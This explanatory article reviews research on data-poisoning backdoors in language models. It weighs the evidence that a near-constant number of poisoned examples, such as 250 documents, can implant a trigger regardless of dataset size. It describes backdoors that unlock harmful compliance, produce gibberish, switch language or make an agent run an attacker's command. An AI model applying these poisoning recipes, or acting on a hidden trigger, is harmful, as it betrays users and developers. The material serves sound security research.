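# Why a small, fixed number of poisoned examples can backdoor a model trained on far more clean data

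## Backdoors, and two ways to measure how much data is poisoned

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model acts normally until its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then it does something that an attacker chose in advance. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples to the model's training data without touching the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such attack to 2017. That year Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into that class.

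Experiments since 2025 suggest that roughly the same small number of poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a model, however much clean data surrounds them. Most researchers had long assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, so that a larger dataset would require more poisoned examples. The finding is surprising because you would expect a few hundred bad examples to have little effect among millions of good ones.

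### How a model learns from its data

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each such shift is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example that a rate of 0.3 adjusts the weights three times as strongly as a rate of 0.1. The examples used in one step are a batch, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch, so a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch.

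Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a far smaller set of examples that shape the model's behaviour, such as questions with helpful answers or harmful requests with refusals. Attackers can poison the data at either stage, because anyone can publish a web page that later ends up in a pretraining dataset, and fine-tuning data often comes from users or outside contractors.

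### A harmless backdoor and three measurements

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to answer an English question in German whenever the question ends with the trigger phrase "violet harbour clock". A poisoned example is an English question that ends with the trigger, paired with a German answer. Every example the attacker did not alter is clean, whatever its quality. If the attack works, a user who doesn't know the phrase won't notice anything wrong.

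*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor of this kind in some of its experiments on large language models (LLMs), with three Latin-sounding words as the trigger. A switch to German is convenient to study because anyone can check the language of an answer objectively, and the result depends little on how capable the model is. Researchers can also test for the switch in the middle of pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is much harder to study at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse will continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

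Three percentages describe how well the backdoor works:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the percentage of test inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour.
- **Clean accuracy** is the percentage of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the percentage of inputs with a similar but different phrase, say "violet harbour lamp", on which the model behaves normally.

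Suppose a tester asks the chatbot 200 English questions in each of the three forms. With the trigger, 180 answers are in German, so the ASR is 90%. Without it, 198 answers are in English, so the clean accuracy is 99%. With the lookalike phrase, 150 answers are in English, so the near-trigger accuracy is 75%. This model has learned the backdoor imprecisely and treats the lookalike phrase as the trigger a quarter of the time.

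The ASR means little on its own. A model that answers everything in German has an ASR of 100%, and nobody would call that a hidden behaviour. Clean accuracy rules this case out. It does not rule out a model that switches to German after any odd phrase, which is why the third measurement is useful. (All three concern only the choice of language here. Whether the answers are any good is a separate matter, which researchers check with ordinary capability tests.)

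### Count and share

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poisoned share, π, is that number divided by the number of all training examples, N:

π = k/N

Dilution means adding clean examples while k stays fixed. This lowers π, so it distinguishes two hypotheses that otherwise make the same predictions. Suppose 100 poisoned examples produce an ASR of 90% in a dataset of 1,000.

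| Total examples (N) | Clean examples | Poisoned share (π) | ASR if the count decides | ASR if the share decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% | still about 90% | lower; 90% would take about 1,000 poisoned examples |
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 0.1% | still about 90% | lower again; 90% would take about 10,000 poisoned examples |

With batches of 50 and a single epoch, the three datasets take 20, 200 and 2,000 gradient steps. An average batch contains five poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, while only about one batch in twenty contains any in the largest. In all three cases, the model trains on exactly 100 poisoned examples. Dilution adds clean training between them, and the disagreement is over how much of their effect that clean training undoes.

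The two hypotheses are also the ends of a range. Under the count hypothesis, the smallest number of poisoned examples that gives a working backdoor, k\*, is constant. Under the share hypothesis, k\* is a threshold share of N, so ten times the data requires ten times the poison. But k\* could also grow more slowly than N. If it grew with the square root of N, for instance, the attacker in the table would need 100, then about 316, then 1,000 poisoned examples. A small rise in k\* under dilution is therefore not enough to confirm the share hypothesis. And even if k\* is flat over a narrow range of N, it could still change outside that range.

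The gap between the hypotheses becomes very large at the scale of pretraining. There, researchers usually work out the share in tokens, since documents differ in length. In the main pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, a poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 documents came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The amount of clean text depended on the size of the model. The researchers followed a common rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for their smallest model (600 million parameters) and 260 billion for their largest (13 billion parameters). The shares are then

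420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%.

Poisoned text makes up roughly one token in 29,000 of the small model's training data and roughly one in 619,000 of the large model's. If the attack's success depended on this share, an attacker who succeeded with 250 documents against the small model would need about 5,400 against the large one to keep the share at 0.0035%. If success depended on the number of poisoned documents instead, 250 would be enough for both models.

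### Why researchers reported shares

Part of the reason is practical. Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, and Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the 2025 experiments, says this is why earlier poisoning studies tended to be small. A team that can afford only one dataset size has little reason to distinguish the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. When the dataset size N is fixed, doubling the number doubles the share, so a percentage works as well as a count.

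A percentage also fits the natural picture of an attacker who controls some share of the internet. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. They also describe a 2024 pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. The models in that study differed in size but all trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment could not show what happens when the amount of clean data grows. Some mathematical models of learning from corrupted data also support using a percentage, because they predict that the effect of the corruption depends on the fraction of data corrupted.

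Measuring poisoned data as a percentage can mislead, because the same percentage requires an attacker to place far more documents in a larger dataset. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of 12 billion tokens is about 7,100 documents, while 0.1% of 260 billion is about 155,000. A reader who assumes that the attacker needs 0.1% will conclude, solely from that assumption, that large models are safer than small ones, because hardly anyone could place that much text.

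In 2025, NIST still described the amount of poison as a share of the dataset, writing that poisoning attacks on generative models may need only a relatively small portion of it. Slides by Apostol Vassilev on the NIST website put the figure at about 0.001% of the data, which would be about 70 documents in one of the two training runs above and about 1,500 in the other.

### Early studies with small counts

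The earliest backdoor research nevertheless included attacks that used a small absolute number of poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition network trained on around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. In their narrowest attack, the trigger was one photograph of one person. They added five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labeled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that name to the original photograph and to every new noisy copy. Its accuracy on ordinary test faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

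The backdoor that took just five images worked only on near-copies of one picture. A broader trigger, a pair of glasses that could appear on any face, took 57 images to reach an ASR of around 90%. Chen and colleagues also tried other glasses as a "wrong key", an early version of the near-trigger test, and these never set off the backdoor.

The two counts are about 0.0008% and 0.0095% of the 600,000 images. But the network trained on the poisoned images many times, because training ran for 450 epochs and each epoch drew 90 images per person. If the target person had an average number of photographs, around 470, then the 57 poisoned images made up about a tenth of the images labeled with that person's name. On that rough estimate, training used poisoned images more than 4,000 times in total. This differs greatly from a pretraining run that uses each poisoned document once.

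In work on language, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) typically used between 1 and 50 poisoned examples, which, unusually, did not contain the trigger phrase. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to larger models and to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow written instructions. The aim was to make a model treat any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. With 100 falsely labelled examples, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, on tasks it had not seen in training. With only correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would let through, it misjudged 55.6% when there were 100 examples and 77.6% when there were 400.

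Both studies also give reason to be wary of quoting a single number for how much poison a backdoor needs, because a poison count only means something for a given trigger, behaviour and way of training. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images so faintly that a person would hardly notice them, 57 images with purple sunglasses still gave an ASR above 90%, while 57 with large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. They used 756 poisoned examples each time but varied how many training tasks they spread them over. With all the examples in two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a model without poison. With the examples spread over 36 tasks, it lowered them by 42.9 to 46.0 points. Neither the number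 nor the share of poisoned examples changed within either comparison.

Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples in a training set drawn from ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each, so the poison made up roughly 2% of the data. They trained for ten epochs, so the model saw each poisoned example ten times. This repetition mattered a good deal, since after two epochs the attack succeeded on only 21.4% of the test texts. They varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so their result doesn't show whether an attacker would need 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of five million or 100,000, which is the same 2%.

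## The case that the number of poisoned examples decides success

Souly and colleagues varied the amounts of both poisoned and clean data in pretraining and fine-tuning, and their experiments are still the main evidence that the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack succeeds. Fine-tuning gives the clearer test because the same model can train on a small dataset or on one a hundred times larger. In pretraining, bigger models normally get more data, so model size and dataset size change together.

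### Fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight chat model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make it comply whenever the trigger followed the request. Each training set contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests followed by the trigger and a compliant answer.

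The researchers always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a dataset of N examples with k poisoned ones had N − 2k harmless instructions. With 50 poisoned examples, a dataset of 1,000 has 50 refusals and 900 harmless instructions, while a dataset of 100,000 has the same number of refusals and 99,900 harmless instructions. The experiment therefore diluted the poison by adding only harmless instructions, without adding refusals, the clean examples most like the poison.

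Training lasted one epoch in batches of 32, so the largest dataset took 3,125 gradient steps, and 50 poisoned examples could directly affect at most 50 of them. The model saw each example only once, unlike in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, so the number of poisoned examples is also the number of times the model trained on one.

Souly and colleagues trained five models for each combination of poisoned and clean data and highlighted the median result. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied or refused. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was similar across dataset sizes. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker would have needed a hundred times as many poisoned examples in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

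Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high. The researchers picked one model at random for closer testing, which had trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of the triggered harmful requests and behaved normally on all the untriggered ones and on 93% of those with a lookalike trigger.

The same model had lost some general ability, but the poison doesn't seem to be the reason. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the original Llama answered 95% of 100 questions correctly, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison only 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models having trouble replying with a letter after training only on free-form answers.

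### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service

The researchers repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama had. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. It may, for example, update only a small set of added weights or use a different learning rate.

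They then tried the switch from English to German on the same model. The clean data consisted of English questions with English answers. GPT-3.5-turbo itself translated the answers for the poisoned examples, so that the German would be close to what the model already produced. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

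Unlike in the Llama experiment, the data that most resembled the poison grew with the dataset here, because there were no matched refusals and the clean examples were the same kind of question as the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor still stayed in the same range.

The evidence is weaker than for Llama, though. At the two smaller dataset sizes, most settings had two runs, and those near the threshold had three. At 100,000, most settings had only one run because the runs cost more. A range of 50 to 90 also means the required number could rise by a factor of up to 1.8 as the data grows a hundredfold. The results do rule out growth with the square root of the dataset size, which would have meant a factor of ten.

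### A formula for the Llama results

Souly and colleagues also looked for a formula that would describe how the ASR depends on the two quantities. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for one that is simple and fits the data. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 · N^(−0.86^k)

The number 0.86 appears twice in the formula. The one at the front is a ceiling that the ASR approaches but never passes, and the one in the exponent sets how quickly the ASR rises as poisoned examples are added.

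With no poison, 0.86^0 is 1, so the formula reduces to 0.86/N, which is practically zero. Every further poisoned example multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.86. As the exponent shrinks towards zero, N raised to that power climbs towards 1, whatever N is, and the ASR climbs towards 86%. (The ceiling is only a feature of the fit. The model with 100 poisoned examples described above reached 96%.)

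To find how much poison gives an ASR of 80%, set the left side to 0.80 and rearrange:

0.86^k = ln(0.86 / 0.80) / ln N = 0.0723 / ln N

For N = 1,000, ln N is 6.91, so 0.86^k must equal 0.01047, and k = ln(0.01047) / ln(0.86) = 30.2.

For N = 100,000, ln N is 11.51, so 0.86^k must equal 0.00628, and k = 33.6.

Putting whole numbers back into the original formula confirms this. Thirty poisoned examples in 1,000 give 79.8%, and 34 in 100,000 give 80.3%. The attacker needs about three and a half more poisoned examples when there is a hundred times as much data.

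The general solution for an ASR of 80% is

k = (ln ln N + 2.63) / 0.151

so the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. This is extremely slow. Squaring N doubles ln N, which adds ln 2 to the numerator and therefore 4.6 to k. Going from a thousand examples to a million takes the attacker from about 30 poisoned examples to about 35.

The formula does not make dilution irrelevant at every count, however:

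| Poisoned examples (k) | ASR at N = 1,000 | ASR at N = 10,000 | ASR at N = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18.6% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 61.3% | 54.8% | 48.9% |
| 30 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.5% |

With 50 poisoned examples, the amount of clean data has almost no effect on the attack success rate (ASR), but with ten, a hundredfold dilution cuts the ASR by nearly two thirds. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good guide to whether a backdoor will work, but a poorer guide to how well a weak one works.

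This formula's average error on the Llama data was 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points, but Souly and colleagues warn that many functions can look alike within the range they studied. Adding or removing a few data points, or changing the list of allowed mathematical operations, can change which formula the search returns. They also chose the simplest formula that contained all three quantities, including N, so the presence of N is not in itself evidence that dilution matters.

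Their formula for the German task on GPT-3.5-turbo shows the problem. It is

ASR = (2/N)^(0.9^k)

and it puts an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for N = 1,000 and 37 for N = 100,000. The actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may be to blame, since 0.94 also rounds to 0.9 and would give about 54 and 63. Either way, a formula this sensitive to its second decimal place is no basis for predicting what would happen with a billion examples. What it does capture is the weak dependence on N between 1,000 and 100,000, which is already visible in the runs themselves.

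### Pretraining 72 models from scratch

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

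The pretraining experiments used a simpler backdoor than the fine-tuning ones, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the trigger. Each poisoned document was an ordinary excerpt followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

To detect gibberish automatically, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens to which a model assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T, it is

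perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if each were chosen from 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens.

The test used 300 ordinary excerpts. Each model continued every excerpt once unchanged and once with the trigger appended. The researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations, so a model that always wrote gibberish would show no increase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

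The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the increase at the end of training was above 200, far beyond the threshold.

The results at 250 documents are especially hard to reconcile with the share hypothesis. Among the four models trained on the usual amount of data, the 600-million-parameter model had by far the highest share of poison, about 22 times that of the 13-billion-parameter model, so under that hypothesis it should have had the strongest backdoor. But on the chart that Anthropic published, it was the last to learn the behaviour and ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the three larger models ended between roughly 400 and 520. With 500 documents the difference disappeared, and all four ended between about 355 and 460.

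The point at which models learned the backdoor also fits the claim that the number of poisoned documents decides success. At any given percentage through training, models with the same total number of poisoned documents had seen about the same number of them, but the larger models had seen far more clean text. In the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb steeply once they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250. This explains why attacks with 100 documents failed, as those runs ended around the point where the others were just starting to learn the backdoor.

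The figure of 250 poisoned documents, cited in most summaries of this work, is an upper bound on the number needed. The researchers found that 100 were too few and 250 were enough, but tested nothing in between, so the minimum could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. It can't have grown by more than a factor of 2.5 across the four main model sizes, though, while the clean data grew by a factor of 22. If the minimum had grown with the square root of the data, it would have risen by a factor of 4.7. The largest model would then have needed more than 460 documents, even if the smallest needed just over 100, and 250 would have failed.

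However, the largest model also had 22 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, so the model's size could in principle have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely, because they change the amount of data while keeping the model the same size.

### Switching language in the middle of pretraining

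Souly and colleagues ran a second set of pretraining experiments that used less compute. These used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training code and many intermediate versions. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its original training (71,000 of 143,000 batches) and continued training it with poisoned data mixed in. The backdoor again made the model switch from English to German.

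These runs all lasted 300 steps, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Because the dataset size was fixed, the researchers couldn't use the final results alone to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. They therefore tested the models repeatedly during training and plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned examples seen so far.

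A Pythia batch has 1,024 examples, so a 300-step run uses about 307,000. If 0.1% of them are poisoned, the model sees about 307 poisoned examples over the whole run. At 5%, a model sees that many within about six steps, along with only about 5,800 clean examples, compared with about 307,000 at 0.1%. Under the share hypothesis, the model trained at 5% should then have a much higher success rate. But models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates. The main exception was training on batches with a very high density of poison, where models needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

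The team also asked whether clean training that came before the poison would make the model more resistant. They gave ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples to three versions of Pythia, which had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. They used the same learning rate for all three, since Pythia's normal schedule would otherwise have confounded the comparison. Each version reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches. Four times as much clean pretraining had made the model no harder to backdoor. (Near-trigger accuracy did fall somewhat under this concentrated poisoning, so the models had learned the trigger less precisely than in the fine-tuning runs.)

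### Replications

Other groups have since repeated the basic comparison, mostly in fine-tuning. The earliest of these studies, *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), trained models to answer triggered requests with the single word "Sure". It used two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. As in the original experiment, it used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals.

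The share of triggered requests that got a "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, and the pattern was similar at every dataset size and in both models. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the response at about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of both 1,000 and 2,500.

After saying "Sure", the Llama models usually went on to give a harmful answer, even though the training data contained none. The rate of such answers levelled off at around 80% in the smaller model. GPT-3.5-turbo said "Sure" and stopped. Measuring only harmful answers would therefore suggest that 50 poisoned examples had failed on GPT-3.5-turbo, although it had learned the response they contained. The number of poisoned examples needed to make the "Sure" response reliable rose to about 150 when Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the training data, along with the refusals.

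Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a fine-tuned classifier, whether its training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

The largest replication so far is *SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026). They backdoored an agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools) to add an unrequested action once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if the ASR was at least 90%.

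No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when the poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples. If a high share of poison were enough, some of the small, heavily poisoned datasets should have worked.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not, but their data supports the first claim better than the second. They write that success shows no steady trend when they group the runs by share, but it rises, with one dip, from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to 17 of 20 at shares between 55% and 65%. This rise is hard to interpret because runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have higher shares. No run had more than 3,181 clean examples, so 750 poisoned ones made up at least 19% of the data. The experiment shows that a high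 share cannot make up for a low count, but the clean data varied only fourfold, and the results don't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would still work at a share of 1%. Every run also lasted two epochs, so the larger datasets took more gradient steps.

In the same study, success near the threshold varied widely with the random seed. Four runs used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their seed. Their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, although their final training losses were almost identical. The balance of poisoned and clean examples separately affected whether the behaviour stayed hidden. Of the 27 successful models trained on more poisoned than clean examples, only seven took the unrequested action on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of the other 36.

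Some later results don't fit a fixed count. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the best success rate with 1,500 poisoned examples stayed between 42% and 62% as researchers added up to 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, however, adding clean data lowered the best success rate. Mixing in clean data could also weaken the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

Across these experiments, the number of poisoned examples that is enough to backdoor a model ranges from about 30 to more than 1,000. The replicated finding is that, within a single setup, this number changes little as the amount of clean data grows.

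### What Souly and colleagues claim and what they leave open

The researchers call the number of poisoned examples needed "near-constant" in their title, and they write that this number "primarily" determines success. They recommend analysing poisoning by the absolute number of poisoned examples. They also conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert material while the amount required stays about the same.

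Their results support the part about the amount required. Whether attacks get easier in practice also depends on how hard it is to get anything into the data, which they did not test. Anthropic argued when it announced the findings that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data and much less by the number of examples, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. This example also raises the question of whether documents are the right unit to count. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments had random lengths with around the same average in every run, so the experiments don't show whether 25 documents ten times as long would have worked as well as 250.

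Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that stage, fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour removed most of the backdoor's effect. They also tested only a few simple behaviours and suggest that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by agents, might require more data. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in larger models.

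Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then trained each on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, a standard that favors the attacker.

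With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000, it was only 0.6% in the smallest model and 0.8% in the largest, but 20.8% in the middle one. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute some of the irregularity to chance.

Here, 250 documents had no measurable effect, although that many were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. This result is consistent with a fixed count for each behaviour, because the count for this one may be much higher. It is also unclear whether the 250 documents never planted the backdoor or the later clean training erased it. A tester cannot reliably see the behaviour until that training is under way, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format that the test uses.

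## The case that the share of poisoned data still matters

Training reduces a model's average loss, or error, over all examples. With a poisoned share π, that average is

average loss = (1 − π) × clean loss + π × poisoned loss

When one training example in a million is poisoned, the poisoned examples have about a millionth of the weight in the training loss. If learning the backdoor makes the model even slightly worse at anything else, there should be some share of poisoned data below which learning it would raise the total loss.

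Suppose that learning the backdoor lowers the poisoned loss by 5 but raises the clean loss by 0.001, because the part of the network that stores the backdoor could have stored something about ordinary text. The average goes down only if

π × 5 > (1 − π) × 0.001

which holds when π is above about 0.02%. A hundred poisoned examples in 100,000 (0.1%) would be enough, but the same hundred in a million (0.01%) would not.

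Training that holds a model near its starting point has a similar effect. Take a single weight w that starts at 0 and produces the full backdoor at 1. If the poisoned loss is (1 − w)² and the training adds a penalty of 0.001 × w² for moving away from the start, the total is lowest at

w = π / (π + 0.001)

A share of 1% moves w to 0.91, a share of 0.1% to 0.5, and a share of 0.01% only to 0.09.

The argument assumes that no single set of weights minimizes both the clean loss and the poisoned loss. If one does, it also minimizes their weighted average for every poisoned share π above zero, so the optimum doesn't depend on the share. The formula also describes only the point where training would eventually settle, and many real runs stop long before that.

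A pull towards the starting point also doesn't always suppress a faint influence. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model picks up a hidden trait from data with no visible connection to it. The trait usually failed to transfer when training could change all the weights freely, but it often transferred strongly when the researchers restricted or penalised the changes. They suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions, and that the hidden trait may be part of one. These traits are not triggered backdoors, so the result doesn't refute the one-weight example, but it does show that the example is too simple to rely on.

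### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives the most general theoretical argument that the share of poisoned data matters. It concerns a classifier's prediction for one particular input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can get that prediction right with a chosen probability. The conjecture is that, in a dataset of N examples, no method can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones, and that beyond this limit an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of random guessing.

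If n is 1,000, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of ten million. The intuition is that learning the task takes about n examples, and once more than one example in n is poisoned, any n of them will probably include some poison. Wang and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. They prove the conjecture for several simplified classification problems but not in general.

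A defence that comes close to this limit shows where the N/n comes from. The defender splits the dataset into N/n parts of n examples each, trains a separate model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With n = 1,000 and N = 100,000 there are 100 models, and if they all agree on the clean data, the attacker has to change about 50 votes. With the same n and N = 10,000,000, the attacker has to change about 5,000. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples this kind of defence could tolerate on one image dataset, and more than tripled it on another, just by using models that can learn from less data.

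One of the proved cases helps show whether any of this applies to a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data. In that case, there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a model can learn an input's label only by seeing that exact input. The model needs on the order of m clean examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. N/n is then about N/m, which is the number of clean copies of that input in the dataset. The attacker has to compete with those copies, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

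Clean data contains no copies of an input with a secret trigger, so a pure memoriser could not learn the right answer for it from any amount of clean data. That makes n infinite and N/n zero, so a single poisoned example is enough at any dataset size. Strictly, this goes beyond the proof, which gives every input the same positive probability. For a model that can only memorise, the reasoning behind the conjecture therefore implies a fixed number of poisoned examples.

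Real models generalise as well as memorise. A chatbot that has learned to answer English questions in English will normally still do so when the question is followed by a phrase it has never seen. Clean data therefore also teaches the model the right answer for triggered inputs, so n is finite and the limit grows with N.

An attacker may still need far fewer than N/n poisoned examples against an ordinary model, because the conjecture limits only what the best possible method could tolerate. A language model trained in the usual way is a single model that learns from every document, with no vote to outweigh a few bad ones. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, as it does when that number is fixed. The theory is therefore compatible with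 Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes, and it suggests that a defender could make clean data count for more by using a different training method.

The conjecture also concerns one prediction at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that applying it to many test inputs may overestimate what an attacker can do, because the same poisoned examples might not cause errors on all of them. This objection is weaker for backdoors, since all the targeted inputs share the same trigger.

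### When the share and the count rise together

The most often cited experiment for a minimum share comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). (Rando later helped lead the work of Souly and colleagues.) Rando and Tramèr attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

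The attacker in this experiment is one of the people comparing answers. Rando and Tramèr took an existing dataset of harmlessness comparisons, added a trigger word to some of the prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. The goal was to make a language model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) reduced the share of triggered test pairs in which the 7-billion-parameter version preferred the safer answer from 73.3% to 42.5%. The language model was much harder to corrupt, and in the standard setup both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

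Someone who thinks the number of poisoned examples is what matters can point out that the size of the dataset never changed, so the results fit a minimum of about 2,000 poisoned comparisons as well as a minimum of 5%. Ten percent of the dataset was 4,253 comparisons, so 5% was about 2,130.

One of Rando and Tramèr's comparisons seems to show that the share matters. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack worked when the language model trained for two epochs instead of one, but it was weaker than with 5% and one epoch. Two passes over about 1,280 poisoned prompts make roughly 2,550 exposures, more than the 2,130 from one pass at 5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees.

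But the two runs also used different reward models. The reward model trained with 3% poison preferred the safer answer in 38.2% of triggered test pairs, compared with 28.2% for the one trained with 5%. Each exposure with the 3% reward model therefore trained the language model towards harmful answers less reliably, and half of the exposures were repeats.

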